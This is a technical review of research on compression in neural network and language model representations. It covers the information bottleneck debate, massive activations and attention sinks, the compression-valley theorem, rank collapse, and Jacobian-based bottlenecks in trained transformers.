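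To estimate mutual information, they divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same. Training seemed to have two phases. In the fitting phase, which lasted for the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. In the much longer compression phase that followed, the layers lost information about the input.

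Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to randomness in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. They believed compression was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting and do well on new data as well as on their training examples. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

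Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases and then changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. When they replaced it with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the hidden layers no longer showed a compression phase. Using a different method to estimate information, they found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST).

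As the weight of a single tanh neuron grows during training, most of its outputs move towards −1 or 1, so nearly all of them land in the two outermost bins. The binned output then carries only about 1 bit, although the exact values still differ. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive outputs across more bins.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression, and whether compression helps networks do well on new data. Networks compressed just as much when every update used the full training set, which removes that randomness. Some networks compressed and still overfitted, and others did well on new data without compressing.

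One experiment supports selective forgetting. It gave a linear network 30 inputs relevant to the task and 70 irrelevant ones. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, even though its total information about the input did not fall. This happened while the network was still learning the task, so there was no separate compression phase. Measuring only total information can therefore miss this kind of filtering.

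*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the original measurements could not have measured true mutual information. A tanh network without internal noise almost always gives different inputs different outputs, so its mutual information with a discrete input stays at the input's full entropy throughout training. With smaller bins, the estimates approached this constant, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 input patterns.

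They found that the binned estimate tracked clustering. Inputs with the same label moved closer together, so more of them shared a bin. In networks with a small amount of noise added to every hidden neuron, mutual information can actually fall, because noise makes nearby points impossible to tell apart. Compression followed clustering in these networks too. When they added a constraint that kept neurons away from the extremes of tanh, compression almost vanished and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%.

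Later work found exceptions to the rule that tanh networks compress and ReLU networks don't. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that individual ReLU networks sometimes compress, but saw no distinct phases when it averaged over 50 of them. It also found compression with several other activation functions that have no upper limit. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes ReLU networks that compressed on MNIST only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Compression in the sense of clustering thus occurs in some networks, but it depends on the details of training and does not reliably improve performance on new data.

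### Measuring compression in large language models

Conklin and colleagues brought this question to language models. Dividing each dimension into bins would take too much memory in a model with thousands of dimensions, so they used a method called soft entropy:

1. Scale every token's vector to length one, so that only its direction remains.
2. Choose 100 random reference points on the sphere of unit vectors.
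3. For each token, calculate the cosine between its vector and every reference point, divide by a small constant called the temperature, and apply softmax. This gives 100 shares that sum to one, with the largest shares going to the closest points.
4. Average the shares over all tokens, separately for each layer.
5. Calculate the Shannon entropy of each layer's average shares, divide it by log 100 so that it lies between 0 and 1, and average over the layers.
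6. Repeat the calculation for each group of tokens that have the same label, and average the results according to how common each label is. Subtract this from the overall entropy to estimate mutual information.

The temperature depends on the width of the model, because random directions in a high-dimensional space have cosine similarities close to zero. For a width of 4,096, the temperature is about 0.005.

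The whole preceding text would be an exact label for the input, but most long texts occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues used the current token or the last two to four tokens as the label X. They used the following one to four tokens as Y because a token's vector also affects predictions later in the text.

These estimates are useful for comparison, but they are far from the full mutual information. With 100 reference points, the estimate cannot exceed about 6.6 bits, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 16.6 bits. With single-token labels, the highest value among the finished open models was 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1 bit. Conklin and colleagues say they are not estimating a model's true entropy, and they keep the text sample fixed to compare models.

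### Two phases in OLMo2

Conklin and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 text samples at successive stages of training. OLMo2 7B first gained information about the following tokens. As its prediction error began to level off, its estimated information about the input started to fall. With single-token labels, the information about the following token stayed roughly steady during this fall, as the bottleneck theory predicts. With labels of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell. The researchers suggest that input and target are too similar in running text for the model to compress one without the other.

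The single-token result does not necessarily mean that the model lost the token's identity. The estimate is high when vectors for the same token point in similar directions, so it also falls when the model adds information about the surrounding text, which makes those vectors more varied. This second explanation fits the finding that in models with better benchmark scores, a smaller share of the measured information is about the current token and a larger share is about its local context.

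Conklin and colleagues measure the quality of compression by dividing I(Y; Z) by I(X; Z), a ratio they call optimality. A value of 1 means that every bit the model keeps about the input also provides a bit about the target. They treat the line where the two quantities are equal as the information bottleneck bound, although they acknowledge that the true limit can be stricter. Computing that limit became impractical for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens, so "optimal" here means close to the assumed bound.

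The short labels make even that line less reliable as a limit. The data processing inequality guarantees I(Y; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) only if all the information the representation Z has about the target Y comes through X. When X is just the current token, Z also contains information from earlier tokens, which can help predict Y even when it provides no information about X.

Longer labels also create a sampling problem. If every four-token sequence occurred only once, each group would contain a single vector, the two estimates would be identical, and optimality would be exactly 1 for any model. This may partly explain why models appear closer to the bound with longer labels. Conklin and colleagues consider the estimates reliable for up to three tokens and noisy for four.

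### Model size and benchmark scores

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model follows the same two phases as the 7B model. The 1B model completes the first phase but then fluctuates and slowly moves away from the bound. SmolLM2, a family of models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, also does not approach the bound. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress such complex data.

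Pythia is an exception. Its 1.4B model compresses late in training, while its 6.9B model is still expanding. Conklin and colleagues think the larger model is undertrained, since Pythia saw only about 7.5% as much text as OLMo2 1B. The amount of training relative to model size may therefore matter as much as size itself. The Pythia result also differs from the entropy valley, which deepens with size among Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. The two sets of models barely overlap in size, but the contrast is a reason not to equate the two kinds of compression.

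Conklin and colleagues compared the single-token estimates for 47 open models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the target | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

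The last row measures how well the vectors distinguish responses that people preferred from the alternatives they were paired with. This measure predicts scores better than optimality does, which suggests that which information a model keeps matters more than how efficiently it compresses that information. The preferred responses are often more correct or more relevant, so the link to benchmark scores is not surprising.

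Optimality predicts scores on the mathematics, reasoning and knowledge tests but has almost no correlation with instruction following (0.07). These correlations are across finished models that differ in their data and training methods, so better training could improve both optimality and benchmark scores without one causing the other. Models from the same family are also not independent data points.

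### What the new estimates add to the old dispute

Conklin and colleagues extend the evidence from small classifiers to large language models trained on ordinary text. The two phases still appear with 50 reference points instead of 100 and with text from two other datasets. The explanation based on tanh does not directly apply here, because their method uses directions instead of bins with fixed outer limits.

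Goldfeld and colleagues' objection still applies. Softly assigning vectors to 100 reference points blurs small differences that the model may use. If a vector still identifies the text it came from, it also identifies the current token, and its true mutual information with that token has not fallen. The estimate is better understood as measuring how strongly vectors cluster by token or short phrase. Its fall during training shows that this clustering weakens, which could reflect lost information or a richer representation of context.

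The estimate is even less informative about the middle layers. Because it averages over the whole network, the same fall could come from a small change in every layer or a large change in only a few, possibly near the output. Scaling all vectors to length one prevents an enormous first-token vector from dominating the result, but it also removes the differences in length that strongly affect the entropy of the raw residual stream. Conklin and colleagues' evidence therefore supports compression over training more directly than compression at mid-depth. Their method calculates an entropy for each layer before averaging, so plotting those values by depth would show where the change takes place.

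## The case that one very large token produces the effect

Conklin and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length before measuring. This step makes a great difference in the middle layers, where a few tokens have vectors hundreds or thousands of times longer than the rest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one such token is enough to push matrix-based entropy towards zero, however the other tokens' vectors are arranged.

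### Massive activations

An activation is one coordinate of one token's vector in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median for its layer. When they gave LLaMA2-7B a short sentence, each layer had about 40,000 activations, of which at most four were massive. These four were in two fixed coordinates of two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has massive activations, while in some other models words such as "and" and "of" have them too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the massive activations in Gemma 3 exceed 65,504, the largest value the float16 number format can hold.

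Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge in layer 2 of 32 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early sublayers, usually MLPs, that write very large values into the residual stream. Later sublayers add amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller to the same coordinates, so the large values persist. Near the output, one or a few sublayers write values of similar size and opposite sign that cancel them.

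The early MLP works as an amplifier. For the affected coordinates, its output is approximately

λ (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large constant. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so their output stays ordinary. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input, fixed for each model, controls whether a token becomes massive.

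The first token becomes massive because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards s. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary became massive when placed first.

### Attention sinks

Each head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads put most of it on the first token, which makes that token an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives at least 30% of its attention, averaged over positions. The sink rate is the share of such heads in a layer. The sink's value vector, which determines what attention copies from it, is close to zero, so these heads add very little to the residual stream.

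Normalisation connects the two phenomena. When RMSNorm rescales a vector with two enormous coordinates, those two stay large and all the others shrink almost to zero. The resulting vector is nearly the same for every text, so attention heads can reliably attend to it.

### The theorem

Let X be the representation matrix, whose row xi is the vector for token i, counting from zero. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, x0, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows. Let θi be the angle between xi and x0.

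The squared largest singular value, σ1², is the largest value that |Xv|² can take for any vector v of length one. Any particular choice of v therefore gives a lower bound. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues choose the direction of the first token, v = x0 / |x0|:

σ1² ≥ |Xv|²

= (x0 · v)² + (x1 · v)² + (x2 · v)² + …

= |x0|² + |x1|² cos² θ1 + |x2|² cos² θ2 + …

= M + αR

Here α is the average of cos² θi over the other tokens, weighted by their squared lengths. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular to the first token and 1 if they all lie along the same line as the first token.

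The squared singular values add up to M + R. Dividing by this total and writing c for the ratio M / R gives a lower bound on anisotropy, called p:

p1 ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R) = (c + α) / (c + 1) = p

The earlier limit on entropy then holds with p in place of p1:

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

As c grows, p approaches 1 and the limit on entropy approaches zero, even if α is zero.

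Nothing in the proof refers to language, training or transformers. It holds for any matrix with one very long row.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular. The first vector has length 100 and the others have length 1. Then M is 10,000, R is 99 and α is 0, so p is 10,000 / 10,099, or about 0.990. The bounds are exact because the vectors are perpendicular. The entropy is about 0.10 nats, and the effective rank computed from the scaled σ² is about 1.1.

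Suppose instead that the other 99 tokens have identical vectors, still perpendicular to the first. The table gives the effective rank in both cases.

| Rows measured | Other 99 tokens perpendicular | Other 99 tokens identical |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, raw | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| First row left out | 99 | 1 |
| All 100, scaled to length one | 100 | 1.06 |

On the raw matrix, the measure is nearly the same whether the other tokens are spread as widely or as narrowly as possible. Leaving out the first row or scaling all rows to the same length makes the difference obvious. Normalisation does roughly this scaling before a sublayer takes the residual stream as input.

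The depth of a compression valley also depends partly on prompt length. With the same first token but 1,000 perpendicular tokens instead of 100, the effective rank is about 2.5, because R is ten times larger.

### Evidence from trained models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 math word problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Entropy fell where the first token's length jumped. The layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. Changes in length had a weaker correlation, 0.58, with changes in sink rate one layer later. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its first token is very long in almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate.

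A strong negative correlation is unsurprising, since the entropy is computed from a matrix that includes the first token. It is more informative that the measured entropy nearly equals its theoretical limit in the middle layers of Pythia-410M and Llama 3 8B. The limit remains tight even if α is ignored, so the length of the first token's vector relative to the others is almost enough to predict the entropy in those layers.

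In the Pythia models, the pattern emerged by about step 1,000 of 143,000 in training. It also appeared with code and ordinary prose, and in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, although those three were tested on only one prompt.

One experiment tested causation by removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed about as long as the others. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1, fell to zero, and entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

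The units of these entropies are unclear, so it is hard to tell how much width the intervention restored. The plots label the entropy as normalised, which usually means a fraction of its maximum. If so, 0.5 corresponds to an effective rank of 10 for a matrix with 100 directions. The text gives the same values in bits, and 0.5 bits would mean an effective rank of only 1.4, which is still very narrow.

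The intervention also probably breaks the model. When Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the dominant direction from the output of an early MLP in Llama-3.1-8B, the average next-token loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9 nats, close to the 11.8 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' experiment identifies the source of the low entropy but does not show what a working model would look like without it.

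Other models reach the same state by different routes:

- Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up the massive activation in stages. Removing one stage weakens the valley, and removing all of them eliminates it.
- Gemma 7B starts with long vectors for all tokens. It shortens the others and leaves the first one long, which raises the ratio c just as effectively.
- GPT-OSS gives each attention head a learned option to put weight on no token at all. It still has massive activations, a valley and some attention on the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that this is because the option cannot add a constant vector to the output, so the model still needs the first token for that.

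They acknowledge that sinks persist in some models after the valley has gone, and that models that encode position in other ways or have no beginning-of-sequence marker may behave differently. The theorem assumes a single massive row. With several, they expect the matrix to have low rank, but not necessarily rank one. One direction can still dominate in practice. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different massive tokens in Llama 2 7B become nearly parallel, a case that the α term in the theorem covers.

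### What the large values carry

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
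|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends on the massive values, but they do not have to vary with the text. They work like a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input. A constant has zero mutual information with the input, so these values give later layers essentially no information about the text, even though they account for most of the squared total.

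If every text begins with the same marker, causal attention gives that marker exactly the same vector in every text at a given layer. The longest row of the matrix, which is the marker's, then contains no information about the words that follow.

Massive activations on other tokens occur at positions that depend on the text. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coordinate along the dominant direction with the average for its position. This left the loss unchanged at 2.600 in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 2.578 to 4.437 in Qwen-2.5-7B, probably because Qwen's massive tokens can appear at various positions, so averaging by position puts the large values in the wrong places. Which token is massive can therefore carry some information even when the size of its activations does not.

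### Two readings of the theorem

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the compression is useful. In their mix-compress-refine account, a model works in three phases:

1. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is spread over many tokens, which lets the model build up context.
2. From about 20% to 85% of the depth, massive activations create sinks that largely stop this mixing. The representation is compressed, and a few dominant directions preserve the high-level context while the model discards redundant detail.
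3. In the last 15%, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first is less than ten times as long. Attention turns to specific positions, such as the current or the previous token, and the model refines its prediction.

To support the first two phases, they measured how widely each token spreads its attention, using the average entropy of the attention weights. This entropy falls from above 0.7 in the early layers to between 0.3 and 0.4 once massive activations appear. They argue that limiting the mixing between tokens stops their vectors from becoming too similar. They also point out that several tasks work best with vectors from the middle layers.

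The evidence about attention does not depend on the entropy of the representation matrix. Sinks may well limit mixing, and massive activations may help to create them. The claim that dominant directions preserve high-level context is much harder to defend. In the models that fit the theorem best, the dominant direction is the first token's, and that token cannot attend to later text. Any context the model keeps must be mainly in the other tokens' vectors, and the worked example shows that the raw entropy provides almost no information about them.

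The theorem therefore allows a simpler reading, in which the valley mostly reflects a large constant being added and later removed. On this view, the measure can recover near the output without new information or any unpacking of the other tokens, because the late sublayers cancel the constant and the other vectors grow. This also fits BERT, which has no valley and normalises its residual stream after every addition.

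Delisle and Tan come closest to defending this reading, though they do not discuss whether the middle layers compress information. They argue that massive activations distort the usual scores for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into a small number of learned directions. One autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B appears to explain 99.96% of the variance, but it misses 33% of the "content variance", their term for the variance outside the dominant direction.

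Sun, Canziani and colleagues take a position between the two. They describe massive activations as implicit parameters and their overlap with attention sinks as largely an artefact of architecture, but they regard mix-compress-refine as complementary to their findings. By contrast, *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) interprets near-zero entropy as a collapse of the token representations, a conclusion that does not follow if one token causes the low entropy.

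### Leaving out the first token

The most direct test is to leave out the first token and measure again. Delisle and Tan did this with tokens pooled from up to 128 texts. They subtracted the average from the middle-layer vectors and calculated the share of variance along the first principal component.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
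| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual start marker, the first token explains nearly all of the dominance of the largest singular value. Removing that token must also raise the effective rank substantially. When the effective rank is computed from σ² values scaled to sum to one, it is at least one divided by the largest of those values. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives an effective rank of at least 35 without the first token, compared with at most about 1.5 with all tokens.

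In Pythia and Qwen-2.5, however, one direction still dominates after the first token is removed. This could mean that ordinary tokens share a strong direction, or that a few other tokens are massive. A test on Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the same family as Qwen-2.5, supports the second explanation. Delisle and Tan left out every token whose vector was more than five times as long as the median, which removed only about 0.8% of tokens.

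| Qwen3-8B layer (of 36) | Largest share, all tokens | Largest share, longest tokens left out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | 2.9% |
| 18 | 99.1% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 75.0% | 7.9% |

Once the longest token vectors are removed, a single direction no longer dominates the middle layers, and the late layer has the strongest leading direction. Wang found a similar reversal in Qwen3-0.6B after scaling all token vectors to the same length.

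The evidence from Pythia-160M is less direct. If each text contains a fixed number of massive tokens, making the texts four times longer should divide the ratio of dominant to remaining variance by about four. When Delisle and Tan lengthened the texts from 128 to 512 tokens, the dominant share fell from 87.6% to 66.6%, and at 2,049 tokens it was 33.0%. The ratio fell by a factor of about 3.5 and then by about 4. This is close to what a few massive tokens per text would produce, and hard to explain by a direction that all tokens share equally.

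Normalisation has a similar effect. At the output of Pythia-160M's last layer, the largest share is 64%, but it drops to 6% after the final normalisation step, which rescales each token's vector.

These measurements pool tokens from many texts, whereas the compression valley concerns the tokens within one text. Most of them also cover only the largest share, so the rest of the spectrum could still narrow somewhat in the middle layers. Calculating each prompt's entropy at every layer without its massive tokens would show how much of the valley remains. The existing results make it unlikely that the near-zero values describe ordinary tokens in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B.

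### Models trained without massive activations

If the valley improves performance, models without massive activations should perform worse. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value, giving it a constant to attend to. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard version.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this at a larger scale. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design at a time.

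| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each sublayer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate for each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately instead of dividing by the length of the whole vector. It removes most of the massive activation but leaves strong sinks. Ignoring early positions in training weakens the sinks but makes the largest activation ten times its usual size. Massive activations and sinks can therefore occur separately, although they normally occur together. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also describes a strong sink in a model without large outliers. None of these changes made perplexity worse,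 but perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a loss on particular tasks could go unnoticed.

The gate suppresses both the attention sink and the very large activations. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token's vector, so it can switch off a head that has nothing to add, and that head no longer needs a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that gating reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in an earlier study, and that Qwen3-Next has since adopted the design. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the average largest activation in the same study fell from about 1,053 to 94. That review cautions that the evidence covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens, shorter than many newer models accept.

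Kim and colleagues also measured effective rank in a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters. They first gave every coordinate the same variance, and effective rank was still higher after the gate than before it. They measured the output of attention, not the residual stream, so the result does not show directly what happens to the valley.

*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) compared gated and standard transformers with about 450 million parameters. The gated model had a slightly lower perplexity, 14.64 versus 14.79, so gating did not make prediction worse at that size either. To show that models can also work without the valley, researchers would need to measure the entropy of the residual stream in models that lack massive activations.

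## The case for lost information or wasted capacity

The first token's size explains much of the valley in several models, but the middle layers could still lose information about the rest of the text, or leave part of the model's width or depth unused. Plenty of unused width would make lost information somewhat harder to explain, because the model would have room to keep the information.

### Rank collapse in pure attention

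The oldest argument for loss is that attention produces a weighted average of token vectors, and repeated averaging makes vectors alike. In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved how fast this happens in a network made only of attention layers, with no MLPs or skip connections. A skip connection carries a vector past a sublayer unchanged, so the sublayer only adds to it.

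They split the representation matrix, with one row per token, into a part that is the same in every row and a remainder R. When R is small, a layer works as follows:

1. Attention scores come from products between pairs of token vectors. If the tokens are nearly alike, they all score the other tokens in nearly the same way.
2. After softmax, every token therefore takes nearly the same weighted average.
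3. The output rows differ less than the input rows did, which makes the next layer's weights more alike still.

R enters the scores twice and the average once, so each layer roughly cubes its size. For L layers with H heads each, the bound is

|R after L layers| ≤ (4βH / √q)^((3^L − 1)/2) × |R at the start|^(3^L)

where β limits the size of the weights and q is the number of coordinates in a query or key. If the first factor is 1 and R starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The rows are then practically identical, and the matrix has almost exactly rank one.

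Dong and colleagues also showed that this argument fails for networks with skip connections. They treated the network as a sum of paths that, at each layer, either pass through a head or skip the layer. The path that skips every layer delivers the input unchanged. They proved that, with skip connections, infinitely many settings of the weights keep R from shrinking at any depth. This doesn't guarantee that trained weights are among those settings, and they left a tight lower bound as an open problem. MLPs help less, because they can slow the collapse by magnifying differences between tokens, but the bound keeps its doubly exponential form.

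Later work mostly agrees that skip connections prevent collapse, with some conditions. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a result that they do so only when combined with large weights. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes networks of 9 to 11 million parameters that collapsed when the skip connection was weak. With the skip connection intact, neither higher weight decay nor larger initial weights caused a collapse.

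Researchers agree less about whether layer normalisation helps to prevent collapse. Dong and colleagues concluded that it plays no role, but the formula they analysed rescales each coordinate across tokens, whereas layer normalisation in a transformer rescales each token's vector separately. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) credits a later paper with proving that normalisation can help to prevent collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* says that this result applies to MLP networks, not to self-attention.

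Rank collapse also describes the compression valley poorly. If all the rows became identical, further attention layers would keep them identical, so the spectrum could not recover near the output as it does in trained models. Rank collapse removes the differences between tokens, whereas a valley caused by one very long first-token vector can leave the other tokens distinct.

### Prompts that end up too close together

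A model with skip connections can still have trouble telling two texts apart if their vectors differ by less than the rounding error. Suppose an attention head attends equally to n digits, all 1s except for a single 0. The average is 1 − 1/n. In bfloat16, the nearest number below 1 is about 0.996, so the average rounds to exactly 1 when n is more than 512.

In *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved a more general version. They compared a sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once. If the influence of position fades with distance, the last token's final vectors in the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. In Gemma 7B, they compared prompts containing a run of ones with prompts containing one extra 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was near the limit of machine precision. Varying the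 digits delayed the convergence, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

They also found the same kind of error in Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time. When they asked it for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it started answering "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit.

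To explain this difference, Barbero and colleagues derived an upper limit on how strongly the final output can respond to each input token. The limit adds up all the attention paths from that token to the last position. An early token has many paths because its information can pass through any of the positions in between, whereas the last token has only the path through its own position. The derivation treats attention weights as fixed. Because it gives only an upper limit, having many paths allows a strong response but does not guarantee one.

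All of this concerns the last token's vector after the last layer, so it doesn't show that information is lost in the middle of the network. The zero has its own row in the representation matrix, and a later token can attend to that row directly. In another of their results, Gemini did much better with a hint that the digit might not be a 1, which suggests that the information was still there. If the hint came after the digits, causal attention would have left the digits' own vectors unchanged, so the model must already have had the information it failed to use without the hint.

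Direct searches for collisions also suggest that complete loss is rare. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that different prompts never produced identical last-token vectors in its tests. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits caused a modest number of collisions in the deepest layers. These searches covered only samples of prompts, so unusual texts such as very long runs of one digit could still collide.

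Two vectors can be close together without being identical. *TIDE* (2026) used sentences that differed in one token and measured the distance between the two tokens' vectors in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-type model. In the examples it shows, the distance stayed small until the last few layers. Residual stream vectors tend to get longer towards the output, so some of the late increase could come from length rather than direction. The next layer may also be able to use a small difference.

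*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a follow-up led by Barbero, argues that attention sinks protect against this problem by limiting how much tokens mix, much as in the mix-compress-refine account. Deeper models and longer contexts should therefore need stronger sinks.

### How small changes travel through the layers

Another way to look for a bottleneck is to change a vector slightly and see how much of the change reaches the output. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that converts a tiny change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. Because the layer adds an update to its input, the Jacobian is

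J = I + (the Jacobian of the update)

where I is the identity matrix, which passes every change through unmodified. By the chain rule, the product of the Jacobians describes the whole stack:

P = J31 × J30 × … × J0

for a model with 32 layers. Each singular value of P is the factor by which a tiny change along one direction has grown or shrunk by the end.

*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) studied such products in untrained stacks of MLP blocks. Without the identity term, every block removes some effective rank, and the losses build up with depth. When Everett added a skip connection only at every fourth block, the rank fell between the skips and rose again at each one. Normalising the stream after each addition makes the rank collapse, but normalising only the input to each block, as most current models do, lets it level off. But if nearly all the signal goes around the blocks, the network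 behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a single deep one.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) similarly analyzes trained models, using 1,000 Wikipedia texts. It computes effective rank from scaled σ², while Everett used scaled σ, so their values are not comparable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian of the last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, while the product of the Jacobians of all 32 layers has an effective rank of 6.7. The steepest fall comes from the early layers, not the middle ones. The product for all 42 layers of Gemma 4 E4B has an effective rank of 5.9.

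The full product of an untrained copy of OLMo 3 7B, used as a control, has an effective rank of about 326. After training it is about 42, roughly an eightfold fall, so training creates most of the bottleneck. The true difference may be larger, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 strongest directions when multiplying the matrices, which prevents the untrained figure from exceeding 512. They describe the fall as two orders of magnitude, but they are comparing the trained product with a single untrained layer, which has an effective rank of about 4,006.

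### Removing the non-normal part

They then asked what property of the Jacobians causes the bottleneck. One candidate was the eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions that it does not turn. Another was non-normality, which allows a matrix to stretch some directions far more than its eigenvalues suggest. Consider the matrix

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 10 |
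| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

Both eigenvalues are 1, but the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099. The squared effective rank is 1.001. Replacing the 10 with zero leaves the eigenvalues unchanged and raises the effective rank to 2.

A Schur decomposition puts any square matrix into this triangular form, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the non-normal part above it. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobians over the texts, decomposed the averages, removed the non-normal part and multiplied the resulting matrices together again.

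| Model | Effective rank of the full product | Non-normal part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 45.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 55.5 | 314 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 39.3 |

Doubling the non-normal part in Llama reduced the effective rank to 2.5. Replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size raised the effective rank to about 216, so the bottleneck depends on how training arranges these values, not only on how large they are. Changing the non-normal part had almost no effect in the untrained OLMo model.

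This is good evidence that the bottleneck is learned. But the explanation is only partial for Llama, since an effective rank of 45 is still small for a model of width 4,096. The experiment also changed matrices, not a running model, so it does not show whether the model could still predict text without the non-normal part.

### Whether only seven directions survive

Fernando and Guitchounts draw a stronger conclusion than the measurements support. They write that of Llama's 4,096 input directions, "only about seven survive end-to-end", and that the bottleneck limits how many independent features a single pass can carry from the embedding to the output.

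An effective rank of seven is a weighted count that weak directions hardly affect. Suppose P had seven singular values of 1 and 4,089 of 0.001. Its effective rank would be 7.06 if computed from normalized σ², but about 142 if computed from normalized σ. P would shrink changes along the weak directions to a thousandth of their size, but would not erase them. Similarly, the two-by-two matrix above has an effective rank of almost 1 but is invertible, so its output determines both input coordinates exactly.

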